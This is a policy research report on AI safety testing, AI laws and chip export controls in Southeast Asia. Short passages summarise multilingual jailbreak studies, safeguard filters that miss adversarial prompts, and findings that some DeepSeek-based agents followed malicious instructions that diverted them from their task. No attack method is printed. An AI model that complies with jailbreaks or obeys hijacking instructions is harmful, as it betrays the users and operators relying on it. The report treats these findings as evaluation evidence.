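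Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the Asia-Pacific, said that Singapore does not get priority access to the company's unreleased models. Organizations in Singapore can apply to Anthropic's verification program for cybersecurity work, but so can organizations elsewhere. The agreement may help the institute design better tests, but none of its known terms would let Singapore delay a model's release.

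Singapore is also an investor in Anthropic and a customer. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026, and more than 1,500 officers at the Government Technology Agency use Anthropic's coding tool. These ties give Singapore a strong interest in knowing whether Claude is safe, and they may help it get the company's attention. They also mean a damaging test result could cost the state money. There is no sign that this has influenced any evaluation, but publishing the methods and results would make the evaluations easier to trust.

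### Do American and Chinese models get the same tests?

Singapore's testing tools do not depend on a model's nationality, but its test programs and agreements have involved American developers more often.

| | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Ready-made connections to OpenAI and Anthropic | Many open models available through connections to Hugging Face and Together; others need a custom connection |
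| First red-teaming challenge | Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 | None |
| Case studies in the agentic framework | Google and Workday | Tencent |
| Agreements on testing models | Microsoft and Anthropic | None known |

The missing ready-made connections are a small obstacle, since writing a custom one takes few lines of code, according to AI Verify Foundation. A company in Singapore could run the same starter kit tests on chatbots built with Claude and Qwen. AI Singapore's public leaderboard, SEA-HELM, already compares American and Chinese models on the same tests in Southeast Asian languages, though these tests measure language ability more than dangerous capabilities.

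The first red-teaming challenge did not include a Chinese model, which is harder to explain, since experts from China took part and Alibaba had already released several versions of Qwen. IMDA may have chosen models that its partners knew or could easily access, so the omission is weak evidence of political bias. But it left Singapore without comparable results for models that many companies in the region use.

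Singapore mostly tests models after their release. All four models in the first challenge were already public. A business can run the starter kit before launching its own chatbot, but the model behind it has usually been released by then. Singapore would need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and Anthropic has said that Singapore gets no priority. No Chinese developer is known to have offered Singapore early access either.

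Singapore needs less cooperation from developers to test open-weight models after release. The institute can test Qwen on its own machines for as long as it likes, whereas Anthropic can change Claude or limit certain tests. Singapore can therefore examine some Chinese models more closely than the American models whose developer has signed an agreement with it.

### Does voluntary testing create real assurance?

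Many companies do not know how to test a chatbot, and Singapore's voluntary approach gives them free software, worked examples and a list of competent testers. IMDA's kits are also easy to revise, like ASEAN's guides. Customers can press companies to run the tests by refusing to buy products without them. A hospital, for instance, could require an accredited tester's report in its contract.

The main objection is that companies choose their own tests and face no consequence for a bad result. A bank could test its safest chatbot with 20 easy prompts and publish the report only if the chatbot did well, without lying or breaking a rule. Accreditation helps improve the quality of testers, but the client still decides which system to submit and whether to share the results. If the client also pays, the tester has a reason to be lenient.

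Members of parliament have raised this problem repeatedly. In May 2026, the opposition member Sylvia Lim asked what would cause the government to turn the agentic framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) named no specific trigger and answered that it would keep monitoring how organizations use agents and adjust the framework as necessary. When another member asked in August about mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) referred to a reply from July.

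That July reply is the government's fullest defense. MDDI (2026) argued that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. For example, employers that use AI will have to follow the Workplace Fairness Act when it takes effect, and police can already use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. The government promises to act where existing measures fall short and a suitable response is available, and gave the example of a law against manipulated content depicting election candidates. It said voluntary guidelines also give regulators useful feedback before they decide on future policy.

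Relying on existing laws works well for familiar harms. An employer must still treat applicants fairly when a model ranks them, and the risk of a complaint gives it a reason to test the model honestly, even if no law requires testing. This approach works less well for harms that are hard to trace or reverse. A rejected applicant may never learn that a model was biased, and punishing a company after its AI agent has destroyed medical records would not restore them. Enforcing laws on fair hiring and scams also would not show whether a new model can help someone attack a power station.

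Singapore may be moving toward firmer rules. In September 2026, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and said that "in time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI" (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering further measures.

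Under aviation rules, an airline cannot have only its easiest aircraft inspected and keep flying the others. Singapore could apply the same principle first to banks and hospitals, by requiring them to have high-risk AI applications tested before launch and to send regulators every result. It already has the test kits and a few accredited testers. Such a requirement would cover the applications these organizations run in Singapore, but an American or Chinese developer could still release a new model abroad before anyone in Singapore had examined it.

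## Does hedging split AI evaluation into separate regimes?

There is little sign so far that hedging is splitting AI evaluation into separate regimes. Southeast Asian countries are writing different AI laws, but the laws put the same duties on American and Chinese suppliers, and there is no known case of an ASEAN government rejecting another country's AI test results. The widest gap is between the United States and China, where the same chatbot answer can pass one country's official test and fail the other's.

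Fragmentation can mean that countries impose different legal duties to test, use different methods, or refuse to accept results from another country's testers. Refusals would cost companies the most, since they would have to repeat tests. Differences in method matter more to the public, because a chatbot that passes a test in English may still be unsafe in Thai.

### AI laws in four countries

Vietnam has gone furthest. Its AI law (LuatVietnam's English version, *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15*, 2025) took effect on 1 March 2026 and sorts AI systems into three risk classes. High-risk systems could do significant damage to people's lives, health or rights, or to national interests. Medium-risk systems could mislead people who do not realize they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk. Companies classify their own systems and must report medium- and high-risk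 ones to the Ministry of Science and Technology before launch.

A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which confirms that it meets the law's requirements, such as those for risk management, data quality and human oversight. An outside body must assess some systems, and companies may assess the rest themselves. These duties apply only to systems on an official list, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster counts 46 entries on the list, including 31 in transportation and two in banking.

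Vietnam's law does not distinguish between American and Chinese suppliers. Any foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam, plus a commercial presence or an authorized representative if an outside body must certify the system. Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* explains that the duty to classify applies to finished systems, not to models on their own. A company in Hanoi that builds a product on Alibaba's Qwen has to classify that product, but Alibaba does not have to classify Qwen.

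Malaysia is still preparing its law. The government published its proposals in July 2026, and Digital Minister Gobind Singh Deo expected to bring a bill to parliament in early 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) describes three tiers that look like Vietnam's but work differently. Malaysia would ban systems built or used with intent to cause harm. Systems that create a risk of harm without such intent would be high-risk and would need a risk assessment, documentation and human oversight. The bill would apply to any AI system used by an organization established in Malaysia, wherever the servers are.

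Thailand released a new draft AI act in July and closed its public consultation on 14 August. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in principles of Artificial Intelligence Act* lists no step after that. Under the draft, a royal decree would name the high-risk systems. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) reports that these could be systems that affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. Foreign providers would need a local representative, and fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht.

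Indonesia has relied on softer rules. In December 2023, its communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics that gives companies principles to follow but does not require them to test a system before launch. By late 2025, the government had drafted two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics.

| Country | Main instrument | Duty to assess a system before launch |
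|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Law in force since March 2026 | Classification for all systems; conformity assessment for listed high-risk ones |
| Malaysia | Bill due in early 2027 | Proposed for high-risk systems |
| Thailand | Draft act, after consultation | Left largely to later decrees and guidelines |
| Indonesia | Ethics circular from 2023 | None in the circular |

### One bank chatbot in three countries

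Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to offer its chatbot through its subsidiaries in Vietnam, Malaysia and Thailand. The chatbot runs on either Claude or Qwen and answers questions about fees and accounts.

In Vietnam, the bank counts as the chatbot's provider because it puts the chatbot into service under its own name, even though another company trained the model. The bank would probably classify the chatbot as medium-risk, because a customer might mistake it for an employee. It would then prepare a dossier on the chatbot's purpose, users, data and safeguards. An existing data protection assessment can replace that dossier or form part of it, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The decree also accepts equivalent international standards for technical documents, so the bank might be able to reuse some of its Singapore paperwork.

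Vietnam's central bank has separate rules. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft circular on AI deployment in banking* (2026) describes the April draft, which required an information security test before a bank launched any AI system, and an impact assessment for high-risk systems. The final circular took effect in November and may differ on these points. If it kept the security test, the simple chatbot needs both that test and the classification dossier in Vietnam.

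The count rises to four if the chatbot can also make payments. Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026) reports that a system is high-risk if it automatically makes payments above 10 million dong (about $380) each, or 20 million dong a day, for an individual customer. For a high-risk chatbot, the bank would also need a conformity assessment and, under the draft, an impact assessment. A payment chatbot in use before 15 August 2026 has until September 2027 to meet the AI law's high-risk duties but only until March 2027 to meet the central bank's.

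Malaysia has no AI law yet, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Bank Negara Malaysia Issues Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence* described the central bank's work on AI as still exploratory. Under the July proposals, whether an AI system is high-risk would depend on a list of harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of liberty, and breach of any written law. The list omits financial loss, but a chatbot that revealed a customer's balance would probably break privacy or banking law, so a cautious bank would treat it as high-risk and do one risk assessment.

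Thailand's draft AI law would impose transparency duties on chatbots, according to Baker McKenzie's *Thailand draft AI Act* (2026). The draft does not list banking as a high-risk field, so a bank's chatbot would need no formal assessment unless a later decree required one. The bank would still have good reason to test it, because the draft would make companies liable for damage even without negligence.

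| What the chatbot does | Vietnam | Malaysia | Thailand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | 2 | None now; probably 1 under the bill | None now or under the draft |
| Also makes payments above the threshold | 4 | None now; probably 1 under the bill | None now; depends on later decrees under the draft |

These figures cover only assessments under AI rules and exclude the one Vietnam requires when companies send personal data abroad. Most of the work comes from Vietnam's own rules, and the bank would have to do it even if it operated only in Vietnam. The number of assessments is also the same for Claude and Qwen. If hedging had split the region into an American and a Chinese regime, the choice of model should have changed that number or who could carry out the assessments.

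### How far the set-up moves a score

An international network of government AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, has run three joint exercises to test how well their evaluation methods match. Singapore is the network's only ASEAN member, and China is not a member.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used school mathematics problems, reading questions and a general knowledge test in 14 languages. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledged that leading models probably already scored near the top on some of these tests. The institutes used them anyway because they wanted to learn how to test together. South Korea's institute concluded from the exercise that the institutes needed to match their methods.

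Small choices in how a test is run can change the score a great deal. Suppose an AI agent has a 30 percent chance of breaking into a test computer on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 30 percent. If each attempt is independent, a laboratory that allows five attempts and counts one success as a pass will report about 83 percent. Both scores are correct, but a minister who saw only the scores might conclude that the laboratories had tested different agents.

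Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, in early 2025, which examined whether results change with the language of the test (Singapore AISI, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The institutes tested Mistral Large, from France, and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Malay. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to defeat safeguards. People and language models graded the answers. According to Korea AISI, the exercise exposed imperfect translations, subjective scoring and the limits of automatic grading.

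In July 2025, the network tested agents. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that they behaved safely in about 40 percent of the English tests. The highest safe-behavior rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. The best combinations of model and risk reached only 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the earlier exercise on conversation.

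The models, test questions and topics also changed between the two exercises, so the drop does not measure how much more dangerous a model becomes when it can use tools. It does show that a high safety score from a conversation test is poor evidence that an agent is safe. A Vietnamese regulator reviewing the payment chatbot would need to know which kind of test the bank had run, regardless of the tester's country.

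The exercises also show that governments with very different AI laws can agree on common tests. The European Union has a binding AI Act and Singapore relies on voluntary guidance, yet both helped test agents in 2025. The United States helped run the first exercise but did not take part in the agent exercise. The network has also done little to connect with Chinese evaluation, since no Chinese institute took part and the first two exercises did not test a Chinese model.

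### Safety in Southeast Asian languages

Several research teams have found that AI safeguards work less well in the region's languages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in nine languages besides English, including Vietnamese, Thai and Javanese. The models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in the languages with the least training data, such as Javanese, as in those with the most. Newer models have since replaced both, so the ratio may not hold for current systems.

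*SEALGuard* (2025) examined the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests to AI models. The researchers collected more than 260,000 prompts in ten languages and tested LlamaGuard, a filter from Meta. Compared with its performance in English, LlamaGuard's success rate across several languages was 9 percent lower for unsafe prompts and 18 percent lower for prompts written to defeat safeguards. A filter they trained on regional languages did much better, which suggests that developers can fix much of the problem if they have suitable data.

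Translation alone does not provide that data. A prompt written for American users may make little sense in Manila, and a translated test will leave out local slurs, scams and political tensions. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) was designed to fill this gap with 21,640 hand-checked examples in eight languages. Even leading models and filters struggled with harms specific to the region.

Some differences in method are desirable. If all eleven ASEAN members accepted one English test, they would have a single evaluation regime but miss many of the faults that matter to their citizens. A better arrangement would combine common rules for scoring and reporting with test questions that each country writes in its own languages.

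### American and Chinese tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones.

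CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American AI exports, so it may have a conflict of interest. But DeepSeek's weights are public, so Singapore's institute could repeat the security tests on its own machines. If it got the same results, ASEAN governments would find them more persuasive than an American warning or a Chinese denial.

China's own tests apply to AI services that companies offer to the Chinese public. A 2024 document from its cybersecurity standards committee, later developed into a national standard, lists 31 risks, from discrimination and breaches of privacy to content that violates "core socialist values". A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of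 those it ought to answer.

The American and Chinese governments would agree about many answers, such as instructions for building a bomb, but disagree about others. If a student in Bangkok asked about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, an answer that followed Beijing's official account could pass the Chinese test but count as a fault in the American one. No technical adjustment could reconcile the two results, because the governments disagree about what a good answer is.

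This is the best evidence for separate evaluation regimes, but it concerns the two powers, not the states hedging between them. Neither test would show whether a Bangkok bank's chatbot reveals account balances in Thai. The division would spread to Southeast Asia if a regulator there accepted Chinese approval for Chinese products and American results for American ones, but none is known to have done this.

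### What the crosswalks connect

Singapore has linked its own framework, AI Verify, to American and international ones through crosswalks, which are tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Singapore has also matched AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI.

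A crosswalk might match AI Verify's checks on human oversight with the part of NIST's framework about defining who oversees an AI system. A bank that had already written an oversight policy for AI Verify could use the same policy for NIST's framework. This reduces paperwork, but it does not oblige anyone to accept the bank's test results.

ISO/IEC 42001 goes further because an outside auditor can certify that an organization follows it. In January 2026, FPT (2026) announced that it was the first company in Vietnam and the second in Southeast Asia to earn the certificate. A customer in Malaysia could recognize the certificate without studying Vietnamese law. But it covers FPT's procedures for managing AI, and the company could follow all of them and still release a chatbot that leaks data.

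There is no known crosswalk between AI Verify and China's content tests, but an indirect link exists because China has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. A Chinese company and a Singaporean one could therefore describe how they manage AI in the same terms, even though their governments would judge some of their chatbots' answers differently.

WAICO might one day build a closer link or create a rival set of standards. Hao (2026) suggests in *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* that WAICO could lower some of the costs of adopting AI if it supports compatible standards. But it has no known testing standard or plan to accredit laboratories so far, so its ASEAN signatories have no WAICO method to use in place of Singapore's or NIST's.

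### Who would accept whose results?

Vietnam could accept foreign assessments. Its AI law encourages mutual recognition, in which two countries accept each other's assessment results, and allows assessments by bodies that Vietnam has registered or recognized. The government had also drafted general rules on recognizing foreign product assessments, according to Product Compliance Institute's *Vietnam* (2025). A tester that Singapore has accredited might qualify, but the law does not guarantee it.

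VCI Legal's *Vietnam's new AI Decree 142* warns that it remains unclear which organizations Vietnam has licensed to assess AI systems. A bank with an excellent report from Singapore may struggle to find out whether Vietnam accepts it, because Vietnam is still setting up its own system. The immediate obstacle is this basic uncertainty, which could delay a product as much as a refusal would but isn't evidence of a political split.

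Banking might be a good place to start. In April 2026, ASEAN's central bankers discussed a common framework for AI in finance, according to State Bank of Vietnam's *Deputy Governor Nguyen Ngoc Canh attends Dialogue Session* (2026). ASEAN could also copy an arrangement it has had since 2002, under which members can accept one another's test reports on electrical equipment. This would be harder for AI because, unlike a kettle, a model can change every few weeks. A recognized AI report would need to name the exact version tested and expire when the developer changed it.

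### Would the differences exist without hedging?

AI evaluation would probably differ across ASEAN even if the United States and China were not rivals. Laos, for example, would still have trouble staffing a testing laboratory. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* cites a ranking of governments' readiness for AI that puts Singapore second in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd, and argues that such gaps may make uniform rules impractical.

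Vietnam and Thailand have also drawn on a legal model from outside the US-China rivalry, the European Union's AI Act. Vietnam's law broadly shares the Act's risk-based approach, according to Tilleke & Gibbins. Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, finds the same influence in Thailand's draft bill, which relies heavily on existing regulators and later decrees. Both governments adapted the EU approach to their own bureaucracies.

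AI rules differ just as much among countries that do not hedge. Japan and South Korea are both American allies, but South Korea's framework law sets duties for high-impact AI, while Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI and sets no fines. ASEAN members' AI rules do not match their choice of group either. Malaysia and Indonesia were both founding members of WAICO, but Malaysia plans to require risk assessments for high-risk AI systems, while Indonesia still relies on its ethics circular. Thailand is not known to belong to either group and is drafting a law that has much in common with Vietnam's.

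Hedging could still slow recognition. A government that wants good relations with both powers has reason not to declare either CAISI's or China's results authoritative, so it may postpone the question or test everything itself. But there is no public evidence that any ASEAN government has delayed an agreement for this reason, and the shortage of qualified testers would have caused much the same delay.

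The risk of separate regimes would grow if the two powers made their offers conditional on evaluations. Helberg has spoken of strict standards for Pax Silica members, and WAICO's aims include common standards. If Washington required American evaluations for access to chips and Beijing required Chinese ones for cheap computing power, a state that hedged by seeking both might have to run two evaluation systems as a direct result.

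### The case for several evaluators

Some duplication is useful, because different testers find different faults. If three evaluators each missed 40 percent of a model's serious flaws, independently of one another, together they would miss only about 6 percent. CAISI looked for hijacked agents, Singapore's red teams found more bias in regional languages than in English, and a Vietnamese tester might notice a scam that both had overlooked.

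Having several evaluators helps much less if they share the same weaknesses. Three laboratories that use the same English questions and the same language model as a judge will tend to miss the same things. Three agencies that read the same dossier add even less. Malaysia's planned AI safety institute would therefore add more by testing in Malay than by repeating Singapore's English tests. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) describes the institute as a center for research, testing and new evaluation methods.

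With several evaluators, companies have more results to choose from when reporting, so governments would need to see every test of a high-risk system, along with the model version, languages, number of attempts and grading method. Vietnam could then accept a Singaporean report on whether a bank's chatbot leaks data in English, and spend its own scarce testing budget on conversations in Vietnamese.

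## Is Southeast Asia a way around export controls and safety rules?

Chinese companies have used Southeast Asia to get around American chip controls, and much of this was probably legal until November 2026. No AI developer is known to have moved to the region to escape safety rules.

News coverage often mixes up three activities. Smugglers send restricted chips to China, usually with false paperwork. Data centers in Malaysia or Indonesia rent computing power to Chinese companies, which use the chips remotely. A developer might also move its work to the region to avoid another country's rules on testing or restricting models.

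Smuggling and renting both grew out of the controls the United States placed on advanced chips for China in October 2022. Washington has since relaxed them slightly. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, began to consider sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies that want more powerful chips, or more chips than Washington will license, still have a reason to look abroad.

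### Servers bought for a false end user

The region's best-documented diversion case is in Singapore's courts. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, executives of a group of companies called Aperia lied to their server suppliers, Dell, Super Micro and Asus, by claiming that an Aperia company would be the end user. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that servers from Dell and Super Micro, possibly containing Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized another S$1 million.

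By 13 November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that two of the companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. These are still allegations. *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money* (2026) reports that the four people charged by July had not yet entered pleas. The authorities have not said publicly where the servers went after Malaysia.

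The charges are fraud, money laundering and fraudulent trading, all crimes under Singapore law. Prosecutors therefore have to prove only that the accused deceived their suppliers or profited from the deception, not that anyone broke an American export rule.

A second case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer. American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted chips to China. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The companies now need American approval to buy American technology and will probably not get it. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

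The Megaspeed case also shows how easily people confuse smuggling with renting. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data center. If those chips stayed in Johor, Alibaba was renting them and nobody smuggled them. An inspector could check whether they stayed by counting the chips in the building, but would learn little about what Alibaba had used them for.

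### Chinese developers as tenants

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center, where the engineers could train a model and then take the results home. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the company may have had access to about 2,400.

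The newspaper reported a similar arrangement in Indonesia that November. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Indosat, one of the developers of Sahabat-AI, had bought the servers.

American law allowed this kind of rental for years. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Johor that it could not import into Shanghai. BIS has since made claims about the legal status of some earlier rentals to Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) calls those claims contestable.

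These rentals meet all three conditions for regulatory arbitrage. China faced a stricter rule than Malaysia did, Chinese companies began renting abroad after the rule appeared, and they had little other reason to carry their data to Kuala Lumpur by hand.

### How many chips?

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The 917 servers in the Singapore case would have held about 7,300 chips if each had eight, but the authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That estimate covers smuggling worldwide and does not show how many of the chips passed through Southeast Asia.

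Figures for rentals are also rough. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. If all 700 megawatts were used for AI processors at the density planned for the Batam campus, they could support roughly 330,000 processors. The true number is probably much lower, because many Chinese customers use Malaysian data centers for ordinary cloud services such as social media and online shopping.

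Malaysia's government may not know the number either, because its regulations do not require data centers to disclose their end users. Malaysia also has no rule on Chinese tenants, but Nvidia limits Chinese business to 49 percent of the services its cloud partners offer and asks those partners for some information about their customers.

### The diffusion rule and Malaysia's permits

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the global distribution of AI chips. BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, which would have extended license requirements for advanced chips to most of the world and added controls on the weights of some closed AI models. *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes an exemption for 18 allies and partners, none of them in ASEAN.

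Most other countries would have received an allocation, a limit on the total computing power they could import. According to BIS, companies that passed a special approval process would have had their own allocations, while chips licensed for any other company would have counted against the host country's. A large data center in Johor run by a company without that approval could have used up capacity that Malaysian universities and banks also wanted.

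The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it for another 18 months. In the meantime, companies were unsure which parts of the old guidance still applied.

Malaysia acted during this gap. Since July 2025, it has required a permit to send American AI chips out of the country, but it does not require a license to bring them in. The permit rule gives customs officers a legal basis for stopping smuggled chips, but it does not affect rentals. The Chinese engineers could have trained their model and flown home with the results without a permit, because no chip would have left Malaysia.

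### What the November 2026 rule requires

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 created two license requirements, one based on a data center's customers and one based on its location. BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by remotely using data centers in third countries.

The customer requirement applies worldwide. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule treats a company as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba would count. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

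"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a data center with about 760 of them crosses the threshold. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a modest one, but leading developers use many times more. Both rentals The Wall Street Journal described would be well over the threshold.

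The location requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Sending advanced chips to these countries now requires a license, regardless of the final customer, unless the recipient is an American company or has an American parent. In that case the exporter must file reports.

| Data center in Johor | License because of the location | License because of the customer |
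|---|---|---|
| American company serving American customers | No, if the exporter reports | No |
| Malaysian company serving a local bank | Yes | No |
| Malaysian company serving a Chinese developer above the threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company running product recommendations for a Chinese online shop | Yes | No |

The last row reflects an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. BIS does not consider them the same kind of security threat. But chips used to recommend videos during the day could train a language model at night, and the operator of a data center that only leases out servers may not be able to tell which they are doing.

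Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor already rents 1,000 H200 chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. It has until about 17 February 2027 to obtain a license or cut the customer back to a few hundred chips. Otherwise, it may face restrictions on future chip purchases. Moving half of the chips to a second building would not help if the two sites share work over a network, because the rule counts linked data centers together. The company also could not avoid the rule by not asking who owns its customer. The rule expects data centers to investigate ownership, and "knowledge" in American export law includes being aware that something is very likely.

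The first problem for the Firmus campus in Batam would be getting the chips, because any of its 170,000 planned Nvidia processors that have not yet arrived may now need a license. An American end user might make the campus eligible for the exemption. If Firmus wanted Chinese tenants, fewer than half a percent of its processors would be enough to cross the threshold.

Washington seems to have chosen the countries covered by the location requirement for their role in the chip trade rather than their membership in either power's AI group. The requirement covers Singapore, a member of the US-led Pax Silica, as well as Indonesia and Malaysia, both signatories to China's WAICO. It does not cover the Philippines, which is also in Pax Silica.

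The exemption for American companies also makes hedging harder. A Malaysian data center company has to wait for a license that an American company such as Microsoft can avoid. The rule could leave Malaysia's data centers with fewer Chinese customers and more American owners.

### The first effects in Malaysia

Lenders reacted before the rule appeared. Banking executives told Teoh in mid-November that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data center business had rented space to Megaspeed's subsidiary, lost an eighth of its market value in a week.

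*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes a Johor property consultant who said investors had become choosier but had not left. Projects that rely on Chinese customers would have the most trouble raising money. One anonymous source, a former manager of a Malaysian project, guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The same source said companies had reserved large amounts of electricity early to lock in the price, even though they might later pay a penalty for not using it, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

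The official investment figures predate the new rule, so they can't show its effect. Malaysia approved RM95.8 billion of data center investment in the first half of 2026 and RM123.5 billion of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months. If the two figures cover the same kinds of project, approvals fell from about RM48 billion a quarter in the first half to RM28 billion between July and September. Approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter, and The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns, so the rule can't be assumed to explain every cancelled project in Johor.

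### How governments responded

Malaysia's position changed within two weeks. On 10 November, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because Malaysia had no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had formally asked for help. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By 19 November, Malaysia was investigating the company, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 24 November, the government told data centers not to host or serve any of the seven blacklisted companies.

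Johari also departed sharply from Malaysia's two-supplier policy by saying that data centers should comply with the new American rule and that Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify how the licenses would work.

Indonesia prepared for US export controls on AI chips while also negotiating with the United States. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reported on 27 November that Communication and Digital Affairs Minister Meutya Hafid had a response ready. Four days later, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reported that the United States was willing to cooperate on secure AI exports. Indonesia's WAICO signature evidently had not ruled out such talks, but the US offer was not yet an export license.

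Washington may tighten the rules again. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that companies and governments can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and that members of Congress are trying to add further export controls to the annual defense bill.

### Do host governments have to enforce American law?

Malaysia and Singapore can reasonably argue that the export controls are American law, which their own voters did not choose. A Malaysian company that rents servers to a Chinese customer may have broken no Malaysian rule. Johari said that Malaysia "cannot simply accuse" and would need to know who had re-exported chips and see the shipping documents before acting.

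The hosts can also fairly complain that the United States shares too little evidence. Singapore said on 12 November that it had received "limited information or assistance" from American authorities in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. The United States took about two years to blacklist Megaspeed after it started investigating the company. It had also held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that it considered security risks, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Washington could hardly have expected Malaysia to shut out companies that the United States still allowed to trade.

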